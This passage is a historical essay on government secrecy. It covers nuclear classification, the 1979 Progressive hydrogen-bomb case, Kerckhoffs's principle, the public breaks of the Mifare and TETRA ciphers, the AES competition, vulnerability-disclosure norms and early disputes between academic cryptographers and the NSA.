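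Edward Teller, a member of the task force, had wanted the fission papers kept secret in 1939 and had since become the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb. He still wanted American weapons to stay ahead, but he had come to think that secrecy slowed American scientists more than it slowed the Soviets. The task force agreed, noting that the United States had gained a large lead in microwave electronics and computing after releasing its wartime research in those fields. This suggests that openness helped, but those industries also had large commercial markets, which nuclear weapons did not.

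The Defense Science Board's *DSB Task Force on Secrecy Final Report* left the detailed remedies to the department. In 1972 President Nixon issued an order that reduced the number of officials who could classify information and set dates for automatic declassification, though the leak of the Pentagon Papers the year before had also given him reason to act. President Reagan's 1982 order dropped the automatic dates. Neither order changed the definition of Restricted Data, which only Congress could change.

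Hazel O'Leary, who became Energy Secretary in 1993, did more to reduce secrecy than any of these reviews. She released a complete list of American nuclear tests, the size of the stockpiles of weapons plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and most of the secret research on the kind of fusion KMS had pursued. One newspaper columnist compared her first press conference to the attack on Pearl Harbor. At her request, a National Research Council committee reviewed the department's policy in 1995 and recommended "high fences around narrow areas", which meant protecting a few dangerous subjects strictly and releasing the rest. O'Leary also ordered a year-long review of what the department still needed to classify.

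Steven Aftergood, who writes Secrecy News and took a small part in these events, considers Hazel O'Leary's declassification campaign the biggest break in nuclear secrecy since the Smyth Report and thinks Wellerstein understates its importance. He concedes that its lasting effect was limited because, although nobody could take back what she had released, later energy secretaries behaved more like her predecessors.

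In 1997 a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan proposed the most general reform. It described secrecy as a form of government regulation whose costs nobody had to justify and whose rules the public could not see. It unanimously recommended a law requiring officials to weigh the benefit of disclosure before classifying anything. Release would be presumed after ten years, and almost nothing would stay secret for more than thirty. Congress did not pass the law. In 1998, amid alarm about Chinese espionage, it ordered new checks for Restricted Data in files awaiting release, which slowed declassification.

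### Wellerstein's verdict

*Restricted Data*, Wellerstein's 2021 history of American nuclear secrecy, is the fullest modern account. He argues that the system grew out of particular decisions and could have turned out differently, especially in the 1940s. By the mid-1960s it was so embedded in the bureaucracy that officials could hardly imagine an alternative. He also found that many censors shared their critics' doubts but worked under rules they could not break without losing their jobs or going to prison.

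Wellerstein writes that he still does not know whether nuclear secrecy works. He thinks people have overrated the value of the secrets themselves, because the main obstacles to building a bomb are material and political. Lebovic and Mistry find his answer disappointing from someone who knows the subject so well. But it is reasonable, since nobody can observe how many countries would have built bombs if the United States had published more.

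Wellerstein is much more confident that secrecy is easier to establish than to undo. In his reply to Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, he offers this as the one plain lesson for newer fields, including artificial intelligence. In 1953, critics proposed narrowing the born-secret rule to weapons. Officials who agreed with much of their case later ran the system, but Congress never adopted the change.

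## The Progressive case of 1979 and secrets that outsiders can reconstruct

A law that made private citizens' own ideas about atomic weapons secret could protect the United States only if few people abroad were likely to have the same ideas. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, tried to find out how hard it was to come up with them.

### The Nth Country Experiment

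According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory employed three physicists from May 1964 to April 1967 to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources. They had recent doctorates and little or no experience of nuclear physics. The experiment's name came from intelligence analysts' worry about how many more countries would follow France, which had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960.

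The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes the rules. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, and Robert Selden joined them in 1965, before Pipkorn left. They had to design a weapon powerful enough that a small number of them would affect a small country's foreign relations. They could use the laboratory's computers but not classified information. They still needed security clearances, because any weapon they designed would be born secret. Their supervising committee communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

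The laboratory expected the project to take a year, but it took nearly three. Robert Fulton wrote in *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, a memorandum to a State Department colleague, that the physicists had worked only part-time. They had chosen the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it interested them more. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might have preferred quicker results. Dobson and Selden learned whether their design would work only after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". He estimated that the explosion would have been about the size of the one at Hiroshima.

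The design of an early atomic bomb was therefore a reconstructible secret, one that competent outsiders can work out from public sources. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of American PhDs. But a small country would need to find only a few people like them.

The experiment showed much less about building a bomb. The physicists had no plutonium, and the test of their design was hypothetical. According to an appendix to their report, the reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. The physicists also didn't need a bomb-maker's practical know-how to produce a design on paper. Outsiders can't check how well the laboratory kept its own secrets from the three men, because the Energy Department still withholds most of the design and the men's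 list of possible security leaks they had come across.

Dobson and his colleagues, however, saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion by fusing light nuclei.

### How Morland worked it out

Howard Morland was a freelance writer with an economics degree and five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, commissioned him to write about the secrecy around nuclear weapons production. He and the managing editor, Samuel Day, hoped that people who understood the weapons would be more willing to argue about them.

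Over six months Morland read encyclopedia articles and other public sources, toured weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission and questioned employees. He usually told them who he was and what he was writing. He had never held a clearance or seen a classified weapons document, though some of the people he met may have inadvertently revealed classified ideas. Officials could also reveal information by refusing to discuss a subject. When Representative Ronald Dellums sent the department some of Morland's questions about plutonium production, it classified them.

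Morland was far less qualified than the physicists at Livermore, but he could talk to people who knew the answer, so his success is weaker evidence than theirs that anyone could have found the secret in a library. George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had for years challenged his graduate students to design a workable hydrogen bomb, and none had managed it. When a student showed him a draft of Morland's article, Rathjens urged the magazine not to publish it. The editors refused, so he sent the draft to the Energy Department.

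On 27 February 1979, Day sent the department a finished version himself and asked it to check the technical facts. Officials replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine declined, and the government sued on 8 March. The next day, Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, temporarily banned publication, saying he would think long and hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda.

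Morland and the editors refused security clearances because they would have had to sign agreements that prevented them from publishing. Their lawyers accepted clearances, so they could read the secret evidence but not discuss it with their clients. Much of the press wanted the magazine to give in. *The Washington Post* called the case "a real First Amendment loser", and other newspapers feared that a defeat would weaken the amendment's protection of free speech for everyone.

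### The affidavits and the injunction

Both sides presented their evidence in written statements, many of them secret. The Federation of American Scientists suggested that Warren appoint a panel of experts, but he thought this would only produce more conflicting opinions.

The government's best-known witness was the physicist Hans Bethe, whose 1950 article on the hydrogen bomb had been censored by the AEC. He swore that the public literature did not reveal the design ideas in Morland's article, and that he did not believe scientists outside government weapons programmes knew them. Theodore Postol of the Argonne National Laboratory, a witness for the magazine, swore that any competent physicist could derive them from an article by Edward Teller in the *Encyclopedia Americana*. Postol also drew on Bethe's 1950 article.

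The defence had nobody with direct experience of weapons design until Ray Kidder, a designer at Livermore, came forward. In 1962 he had evaluated the designs of 29 hydrogen devices that the United States tested that year. He disputed the government's technical claims and argued about them with Bethe in letters that Morland later published. In his introduction to the letters, *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence*, Morland calls Kidder the star witness for the defence. Kidder had a personal interest in the case, since he had been trying for years to get related physics declassified for civilian fusion research, but he was also well placed to judge what the article revealed.

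Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, ruled for the government on 26 March. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would also need advanced industry and imaginative scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys. His example was a mistake the French team made in its 1939 fission research, in the equations for how neutrons multiply, which no physicist noticed for about a year. The example shows that experts can miss a simple idea, but also suggests they may not miss it for long.

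Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly banned the article, he would infringe basic rights, but a later court could correct that. If he wrongly allowed it, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Szilard had made much the same argument to Fermi in 1939, but Fermi had at least given a number for the danger. Warren gave no estimate in his opinion of how likely the article was to lead to a war. Without an estimate, the same argument could justify banning anything with a conceivable connection to nuclear weapons.

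The law also required more than a conceivable danger. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government must show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Warren found that Morland's article "could" help a country move faster and "could" shorten the time it needed. In a later finding, he wrote that publication "will result in" direct and immediate damage. But before any damage occurred, a government would have had to read the article, decide to build a hydrogen bomb and succeed, which would have taken years.

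Warren treated the case differently from the Pentagon Papers mainly because the article described a weapon in current use rather than past events, and because this time Congress had passed a statute that allowed courts to stop disclosure. He compared publishing the article to reporting troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had said in 1931 that a government could prevent. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, had argued that publication would show how ineffective the secrecy was.

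Before issuing the injunction, Warren gave both sides a few hours to accept mediation by a panel of weapons scientists, journalists and a lawyer. They did not agree, so he banned publication of the disputed passages until a full trial. As far as he knew, no American court had ever stopped a publication in this way.

### Library shelves and Hansen's letter

The magazine's lawyers soon had new evidence that the secret was already public. Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found a 1956 Livermore report on weapons development in the Los Alamos library. That report and another from 1958 contained detailed information about hydrogen bomb design. The government said somebody had declassified both by mistake. On 15 June Warren ruled that such a mistake did not put the documents in the public domain, and refused to lift the injunction. The defendants could not read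 his reasons because his opinion was classified.

They appealed, but the ban lasted six months. The Supreme Court would not order a faster hearing because the magazine's lawyers had delayed filing motions and briefs. Morland and the editors learned only from the court that their lawyers had given up the right to a faster hearing.

Meanwhile, four scientists at Argonne had written to Senator John Glenn to complain that the government was leaking classified information through its own court filings. The Energy Department classified their letter. *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, printed it in full on 13 June, and other papers followed. Hugh DeWitt, a Livermore physicist, sent a copy of the letter to Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby. Hansen had been running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb, to be won by the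 first entrant whose design the Energy Department classified.

On 27 August Hansen wrote a letter describing a design he had worked out independently from public sources, and sent it to members of Congress and several newspapers. He had not seen Morland's article, but he had learned from the public dispute where to look. The House Committee on Government Operations reported that the letter disclosed substantially the same Restricted Data as the article, though Hansen's design was not as good as Morland's.

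On 15 September the government obtained an order to stop *The Daily Californian* from printing Hansen's letter. The next day *The Madison Press Connection*, a small Wisconsin paper, printed it. The government had not known that the paper had a copy. On 17 September the Justice Department announced that it was dropping both cases because the information was now public. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

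### Why the case settled nothing

Warren had issued only a preliminary injunction, which required him to find that the government was likely to win at trial, and no trial took place. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit heard arguments on 13 September, four days before the government withdrew, and its decision in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) consists of a single word, "dismissed". The Supreme Court had considered only how quickly the appeal should be heard. No higher court decided whether the Atomic Energy Act allowed a ban on publication, or whether the Constitution would permit such a law.

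Warren did not settle the born-secret question either, because he never expressly ruled that a private citizen's own idea could be Restricted Data. He upheld the statute as neither vague nor too broad, which implied some acceptance of the doctrine. But he relied on his conclusion that the article contained important concepts he could not find in public sources. Other judges could cite his opinion but would not have to follow it.

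A prosecution might have tested the law, but in September 1980 the government agreed not to prosecute, as part of a settlement that released about 95 per cent of the sealed court papers. The magazine was left with legal bills of about $250,000.

The case prompted a House inquiry into the government's power to restrict private ideas. The hearings, which also covered university cryptography, took place in 1980, while prosecution was still possible. Paul McCloskey, a California congressman, asked Eric Fygi, an Energy Department lawyer, whether the threat of using the law was a stronger weapon than the law itself. Fygi replied that it might well be. McCloskey thought that nobody could be convicted if the law were tested, and that the uncertainty frightened scientists into silence. The department had reason to prefer an untested law, because it could keep citing Warren's injunction without risking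 its rejection by a higher court. Congress did not change the law.

### Can public facts add up to a secret?

The government argued that harmless facts could become dangerous when combined. It conceded that some of Morland's information was public, but said that nobody had brought the ideas together before. Warren agreed, noting that Morland had needed skill to recognise which facts mattered and to ask the right questions. He mentioned the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who had worked out the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine that many people had seen without being able to do the same.

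*The Progressive* published extracts from the affidavits under the title *The United States vs. The Progressive*. One passage stresses that the references were elementary and easy to find. Another acknowledges, without contradicting this, that a new presentation of such material may contain "aspects not actually yet in print". The defence relied on a wartime espionage case against a man named Heine, who had used magazines, catalogues and conversations to compile reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany. The appeals court held that collecting lawfully available information was not espionage, although Heine's reports were surely more useful to Germany than the separate sources would have been.

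The government was right that a compilation can be dangerous even if its parts are public. A compilation saves its readers work, but how much this matters depends on who they are. A terrorist group might save a great deal of work but still could not build a hydrogen bomb. A government that could build one would already have atomic bombs and the physicists who made them. Those physicists could do in their own offices what Morland had done on his travels, so such a government would have the least need for the article.

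Warren doubted that the secret was so easy to find, because only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. But only six countries had exploded any nuclear device, and all but one of them had gone on to the hydrogen bomb. The House committee's report quotes the journalist William Sweet, who found that experts on the spread of nuclear weapons had paid little attention to hydrogen bombs before the case, perhaps because they thought the damage was done once a country had atomic bombs. He also found that the gap between a country's first atomic test and its first hydrogen test had tended to shrink. France was the exception, taking more than eight years when China took less than three. If the French were slow because they lacked the right idea, their experience supports Warren's point about blind alleys better than the example he chose.

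In *Born Secret* (2005), Morland marvelled that "such a seemingly daunting problem turned out to have such a nifty solution". A neat solution is hard to keep secret for long, because someone who has the main idea can explain it in a magazine article, which nobody could have done for a plutonium factory.

### How the lawsuit confirmed the article

Before the government went to court in March 1979, a foreign reader of Morland's article would have had to decide whether an economics graduate writing in a small magazine had guessed correctly. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, then swore in a public affidavit that the article "describes correctly, in general, the basic principles" of a hydrogen weapon. Jack Rosengren, a consultant to the Energy Department, swore that it went far beyond any other publication in identifying the design used in the American stockpile.

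The department's own rules forbade its weapons experts to confirm or deny the accuracy of such articles, yet a cabinet secretary confirmed Morland's guess under oath. The Argonne scientists thought that the government had therefore disclosed more than Morland had, and they had a good case. Fifteen years earlier, the experiment at Livermore had kept supervisors and designers apart so that not even a raised eyebrow could confirm a guess.

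The government could have filed those two affidavits in secret, as it did with others, but that would only have reduced the problem. To win an injunction, it had to show that publication would do harm, and an incorrect design would have done none, so suing was a strong hint that the article was right. The offer to rewrite particular passages would also have shown the editors which ones mattered.

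Officials could instead have replied to Day with "no comment", as they normally did, and let the article appear. Some foreign physicists would have recognised that it was correct, but they were also the people most able to work out the design themselves. The government had most reason to worry about less capable readers, who would have learned more from the official confirmation. Silence was probably the better policy once the editors had decided to publish, though an official would have found it hard to defend if a new country had tested a hydrogen bomb soon afterwards.

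The dispute also improved the article. A month after it appeared, Morland published corrections based on the Livermore report from the library, Hansen's letter and other sources he had come across during the case.

### Later judgements

In June 1980 the Energy Department told Congress that the Atomic Energy Act had been "an effective legal mechanism", and blamed the failure to stop publication on "unfortunate factual developments". But the law had delayed the article for six months and made it famous. Postol and three Argonne colleagues concluded in a 1981 book that the case had "proved to be a victory for no one" in legal terms.

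Morland came to believe that his article had contributed to the antinuclear activism of the following years, and even to the closure of Rocky Flats, a weapons plant near Denver. But the activism had many other causes, and Rocky Flats stopped production only a decade later, after federal agents raided it over pollution.

Hydrogen bombs have not spread widely since 1979, despite the government's fears. India claimed to have tested one in 1998 and North Korea in 2017, but experts still dispute whether any country has mastered the weapon since 1979. Even if one has, the 19 years before India's claim make it hard to argue that Morland's article helped anyone build a hydrogen bomb quickly.

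Some critics of official secrecy still think that weapon designs should stay secret. Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, told Morland so. The National Security Archive, which often fights the government for documents, wrote in 2025 that it was difficult to fault the judgement that design information deserves special protection, even though access to plutonium or enriched uranium remains the main barrier. Selden, who had helped show that a bomb design could be reconstructed, later worried that terrorists with enough skill and resources could build a weapon. That worry is a reason not to publish working designs for simple atomic bombs, because a group that had obtained the material might have few physicists. It applies much less to Morland's article, which described a weapon that only a state could build.

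## Why cryptographers came to distrust secret designs, 1883 to 2025

Morland and Hansen showed that outsiders could work out the principle of the hydrogen bomb once they had a reason to try. Armies had the same problem with their ciphers a century earlier. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, thought armies should stop relying on secret designs and use ciphers that would stay secure even if the enemy knew how they worked.

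### What Kerckhoffs and Shannon asked for

Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) sets out six requirements for a cipher that many officers will use for years:

1. It must be unbreakable in practice, if not in mathematical theory.
2. It must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy can capture it without causing trouble.
3. Users must be able to pass on and remember the key without written notes, and change it when they like.
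4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

The second requirement is Kerckhoffs's principle. He objected to relying on secret equipment, such as the code dictionary that the French army then used. He thought the secret could leak even if no clerk was a traitor. If many officers carried the dictionary, the enemy might capture a copy in any battle, so in practice only commanders-in-chief could use it.

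Some officers replied that a weak cipher was good enough, because battlefield orders matter for only three or four hours and the army could always change the key. Kerckhoffs answered that a besieged commander's message might matter for much longer, and that an enemy who had worked out one key could read every later message that used it. He also thought it unwise to count on regular key changes during a long campaign.

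Claude Shannon, an American mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, put the principle into mathematical form in 1949. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, he assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", a rule now called Shannon's maxim. He called the assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run because an enemy will eventually find out the system. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie notes in a 2015 preface that the paper grew out of a classified wartime report.

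Shannon also answered people who thought the assumption unrealistic. He wrote that if the enemy doesn't know which of several ciphers you are using, you can treat the choice of cipher as part of the key. This gives a way to measure how much security a secret design adds. An enemy who has to guess among 1,000 equally likely designs has about 1,000 times as much work. Adding ten binary digits to the key has about the same effect, and the extra digits still protect the message after the design leaks.

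### A leaked key and a leaked design

Suppose a police force has 10,000 radios, and each radio has a one in a thousand chance each year of reaching somebody who can take it apart. The force will lose about ten this way every year. If the cipher is sound and each radio has its own key, the force can cancel the ten keys in less than two hours, at ten minutes each.

If the radios are safe only while their design stays secret, losing one is enough to compromise them all. The chance of getting through a year without a loss is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. After a loss, the force has to replace all 10,000 radios. At €500 each, this costs €5 million, and eavesdroppers can listen until the work is finished.

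Radboud University Nijmegen's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* warns that some building access systems may use a single key for every card and reader, so a thief who recovers it can open every door. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, concludes more generally from Kerckhoffs's second and third requirements that a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace, because any secret is a possible point of failure.

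### The Mifare card

Security through obscurity means relying on a hidden design for safety. The Mifare Classic, a contactless card for entering offices and paying fares in London and the Netherlands, relied on it. The manufacturer, NXP, kept the cipher secret, and about 200 million of the cards were in use in 2008.

Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues (2008), in *Dismantling MIFARE Classic*, worked out the card's cipher without opening a card. They built a device for about €40 that could pose as a card, and used it to send numbers to a reader, changing one binary digit at a time and noting when the reader's reply changed. This told them which digits the cipher used. They filled in other details by guessing that the cipher resembled an older NXP one, whose description was on the internet. Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz had already recovered part of the cipher by slicing the chip and photographing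 its circuits, a method that *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* describes.

The cipher was weak. Its key had 48 binary digits, which gives about 280 trillion possible keys, but an attacker didn't have to try them. Garcia and colleagues could run the cipher backwards from a short stretch of its output and recover the key in less than a second on an ordinary computer. They needed only one or two exchanges with a genuine reader.

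### Police radio

TETRA is a European radio standard from the 1990s that police, armed forces, railways and power companies use in more than 100 countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published most of the standard but showed the ciphers only to approved companies that signed confidentiality agreements. For *All cops are broadcasting* (2023), Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels extracted three of the four main ciphers from a Motorola radio.

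One of them, TEA1, takes a key of 80 binary digits and immediately compresses it to 32. The researchers tried every 32-digit key in about 52 seconds on a single graphics card. At the same speed, trying every 80-digit key would have taken more than 400 million years. Meijer and colleagues concluded that the designers had weakened the cipher deliberately.

Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired ETSI's TETRA committee, largely agreed in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He disliked the word backdoor, but said that export rules would not have allowed a full-strength key. Manufacturers knew about the reduction, but their customers generally did not. He assumed that 32 binary digits had been enough 25 years earlier, because computing power had doubled every 18 months since. By that rule, a machine from that time would have needed about two months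 to try every key. A hundred machines, which a foreign intelligence agency could have afforded in the 1990s, would have needed less than a day.

Murgatroyd also said that, apart from TEA1, the flaws were in the published protocol and had nothing to do with the secret ciphers. He was right about the most serious flaw, which let an attacker trick a radio into reusing the stream of digits that hides its messages. Anyone could have found this in the public documents, and the researchers suspect that the secrecy around TETRA discouraged people from looking. But only people who had the secret algorithms could see two other flaws, in how TETRA hides users' identities and agrees on session keys.

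In July 2023 ETSI (2023) recommended that users of TEA1 add end-to-end encryption, an extra layer between sender and receiver. The researchers had suggested it too, but said they could not vouch for products they had been unable to examine. They later examined one and presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025). iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms* reports that one version used AES, a well-tested public cipher, but cut its key from 128 binary digits to 56. If an attacker could test these keys as fast as TEA1's, one graphics card would need about 28 years and a thousand would need ten days. ETSI replied that it had no influence over such products and did not know what key lengths they used, according to heise online's *Digital public authority radio*. Some buyers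 of end-to-end encryption may have been as badly informed about their keys as the original TETRA customers.

ETSI wrote three new ciphers in 2022 and kept them secret too, on what Murgatroyd called the strong recommendation of governments. In October 2023, two months after the researchers published, its committee agreed unanimously to release every TETRA cipher, old and new. ETSI (2023) explained that scrutiny of public algorithms lets people find and fix flaws before a system is in wide use. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* notes that another of the original ciphers, TEA4, also has a shortened key, of 56 digits.

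### The open competition for AES

The American standards agency NIST had taken the opposite approach in 1997, when it invited cryptographers anywhere in the world to design a replacement for DES, the government's ageing standard cipher. Entrants had to publish their designs and explain their choices. NIST accepted 15 candidates in 1998, and rival teams spent the next two years attacking them. They found a serious weakness in Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the conference where its designers presented it. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, to become the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). In 2003 the NSA approved it for top secret information. The best-known attack on AES, which three cryptographers published in 2011, was only about four times faster than trying every key, so it made no practical difference.

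AES did far better than the secret ciphers, though the comparison isn't entirely fair. The Mifare cipher had to fit on a very cheap chip, and TEA1's designers weakened it on purpose. Secrecy kept customers from finding out about either problem, but it didn't cause them. Not all secret ciphers are bad, either. Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness in TEA2, which European police use.

Public scrutiny can also miss flaws for years. SIKE, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, rested on an idea that cryptographers had studied openly since 2011. In 2022 two Belgian researchers broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. Few people depended on SIKE, because it was still a candidate in a NIST competition, whereas the owners of 200 million Mifare cards were already relying on their cipher when they learned it was weak.

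### When secrecy still helps

Under Kerckhoffs's second requirement, designers must assume that the enemy has the system, but they don't have to publish it. Kerckhoffs himself went further and urged the army to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly and its neighbours could copy. But someone with a sound cipher can also keep the design private, so that an attacker has to spend time recovering it.

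The delay can be long, as with TETRA's ciphers, which stayed out of public view for more than two decades. It is less clear who was prevented from seeing them. After extracting the ciphers, Meijer and colleagues learned that researchers at the Ruhr University Bochum had obtained TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source, found the same weakness in TEA1 and decided not to publish. An intelligence agency could presumably have obtained the ciphers too. The confidentiality agreements were a bigger obstacle to academics, who wanted to publish legally, than to spies.

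In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the American law professor Peter Swire tried to define more exactly when hiding a defence works by comparing how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. A covered pit may catch the first intruder, who has had no chance to learn about it. Hiding works less well if attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and tell one another what they find, unless the defender keeps changing the defence. Obscurity therefore suits a military ambush better than a mass-market product. The Mifare researchers could query a reader between 5 and 35 times a second, at no risk, and what they learned applied to every other card of that type.

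In a 2002 paper, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson showed that, under certain assumptions, an open system is exactly as secure as a closed one. He considered a large program with many flaws, each hard to find. If publishing the code makes flaws ten times easier to find, defenders remove them ten times faster, but attackers also find the remaining ones ten times faster, so the two effects cancel out.

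Real systems depart from these assumptions, and Anderson thought the departures should decide the matter. With TETRA, secrecy hindered honest researchers more than spies, which favours publishing. But users could not repair TEA1 without replacing or reprogramming every radio on a network, so publication also put some of them at risk for years. Cryptographers have a good case for publishing a cipher before anyone uses it, when a flaw is easy to fix, but it is much harder to decide what to do about a flaw in something that millions of people already own.

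### From full disclosure to deadlines

Kerckhoffs published attacks on the ciphers of his day and insisted that this did not make him a bad citizen. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, see him as an early advocate of publishing such attacks. Software researchers later had the same argument with manufacturers. In the early 1990s, people who found a flaw usually reported it to the company or to CERT, an American centre that coordinated responses to computer attacks. Companies often took a long time to act, since customers did not know anything was wrong. Frustrated researchers began posting every detail, sometimes with working attack code, on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, a practice known as full disclosure. This got companies' attention, but it also gave attackers the details before a repair existed. In 2001 a Microsoft security manager, Scott Culp,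 called full disclosure "information anarchy".

The compromise was coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher first tells whoever can fix the flaw and publishes after an agreed delay. Without a deadline, a company could ask for silence indefinitely. In 2000 CERT adopted a default of 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, set 90 days in 2014. By 2019 it reported that companies had fixed about 96 per cent of the flaws within the deadline. In 2021 it began to hold back technical details for another 30 days after a timely fix, so that users could install the fix.

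Hardware flaws take longer to fix. In March 2008 the Mifare researchers told NXP and the Dutch government what they had found, and planned to publish the details in October. NXP asked a court in July to stop them, but the judge refused. A company director said afterwards that NXP had wanted to prevent large-scale cloning and needed time for extra security measures, according to DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008). Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) reported that the judge thought the researchers had acted with due care and that society needed to know about a product's defects to act on them. UVA Security Research Group's *NXP Lawsuit* (2008) quotes a report that he would restrict speech only for an "urgent and obvious threat to society". Judge Warren had much weaker evidence of immediate harm when he banned Morland's article, but the worst outcome he could imagine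 was nuclear war rather than cloned cards.

The TETRA researchers waited longer still. They informed the Dutch cybersecurity centre in December 2021, agreed to a year's delay, extended it and published in August 2023, holding back one algorithm until that December. The 20 months before publication gave manufacturers time to prepare repairs, but most users relied throughout on radios they did not know were weak.

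### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

A delay is safer if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. Two American studies from 2017 gave very different estimates of that likelihood.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined about 200 flaws for which a private group had written working attacks. They estimated that outsiders had found and disclosed less than 1 per cent of such a collection after 90 days and about 5.7 per cent after one year. On average, a flaw lasted 6.9 years before it became public.

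In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used records of more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in web browsers and the Android phone system. They estimated that somebody else finds 15 to 20 per cent of flaws within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20 per cent within 90 days.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each set of finders was looking for. RAND's group wanted attacks that would stay useful, so it had reason to prefer flaws that others would miss. The browser and Android flaws came from popular products whose makers pay for reports, which attracts many people with similar tools to the same code. RAND also counted a rediscovery only when it became public. Its figure of 5.7 per cent is probably too low, because it leaves out any spy agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet. Neither rate applies to all software, so someone deciding how long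 to withhold a flaw should ask how many other people are searching the same code, and with what tools.

Both studies predate the widespread use of AI to find flaws. AI makes searching easier, and people who run similar models on the same program may well find the same flaws, so the studies' rediscovery rates are probably too low for popular software today. In July 2025 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers, that until then only attackers had known about. Defenders can now also rediscover flaws that attackers have kept secret, but a researcher who finds a flaw with a widely available model has less reason to expect that nobody else will find it within 90 days.

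## Academic cryptographers and the NSA, 1975 to 1997

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. A thief who tapped an unprotected line could record the message that authorised a withdrawal and resend it until the machine was empty. IBM's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency now called NIST, published it in full in 1975 and adopted it in 1977. DES therefore followed Kerckhoffs's principle, but IBM did not explain its design choices, and the NSA had advised the company.

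### The short key and the unexplained tables

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time. It splits them into two halves and scrambles these in sixteen rounds, mixing in part of the key each time. In every round, eight tables called S-boxes each replace six bits with four. The rest of the cipher is linear, so if the S-boxes were linear too, an attacker could write the whole cipher as simple equations and solve them for the key. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains that this would have made DES trivial to break. Whoever chose the tables could therefore have hidden a weakness in them, and many outsiders suspected that the NSA had.

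A more obvious worry was the Data Encryption Standard's 56-bit key, which allows about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible keys. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University estimated that a machine costing $20 million could try them all in about a day. An intelligence agency might build such a machine, though an ordinary criminal would not. Diffie and Hellman campaigned unsuccessfully for a stronger standard.

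The Senate's intelligence committee investigated the matter and published a four-page summary in April 1978. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the senators found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had helped indirectly with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, in 1979 called the charge of deliberate weakening "totally false". The Senate committee's full study stayed classified, so cryptographers could not check either statement.

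### The Meyer letter

Diffie and Hellman's *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976) introduced public-key cryptography to the open literature. The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to secrets but considered their technique classified. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in a history of the dispute for Stanford's alumni magazine, quotes a rueful comment from an internal NSA history: "Now it was out in the open."

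The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), devised RSA, a public-key system that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. *Scientific American* described it in August 1977, and 7,000 people wrote in for the technical report. The NSA had earlier reviewed Rivest's application to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American basic research. The NSA raised no objection because the proposal was too general for its reviewers to see where the work would lead.

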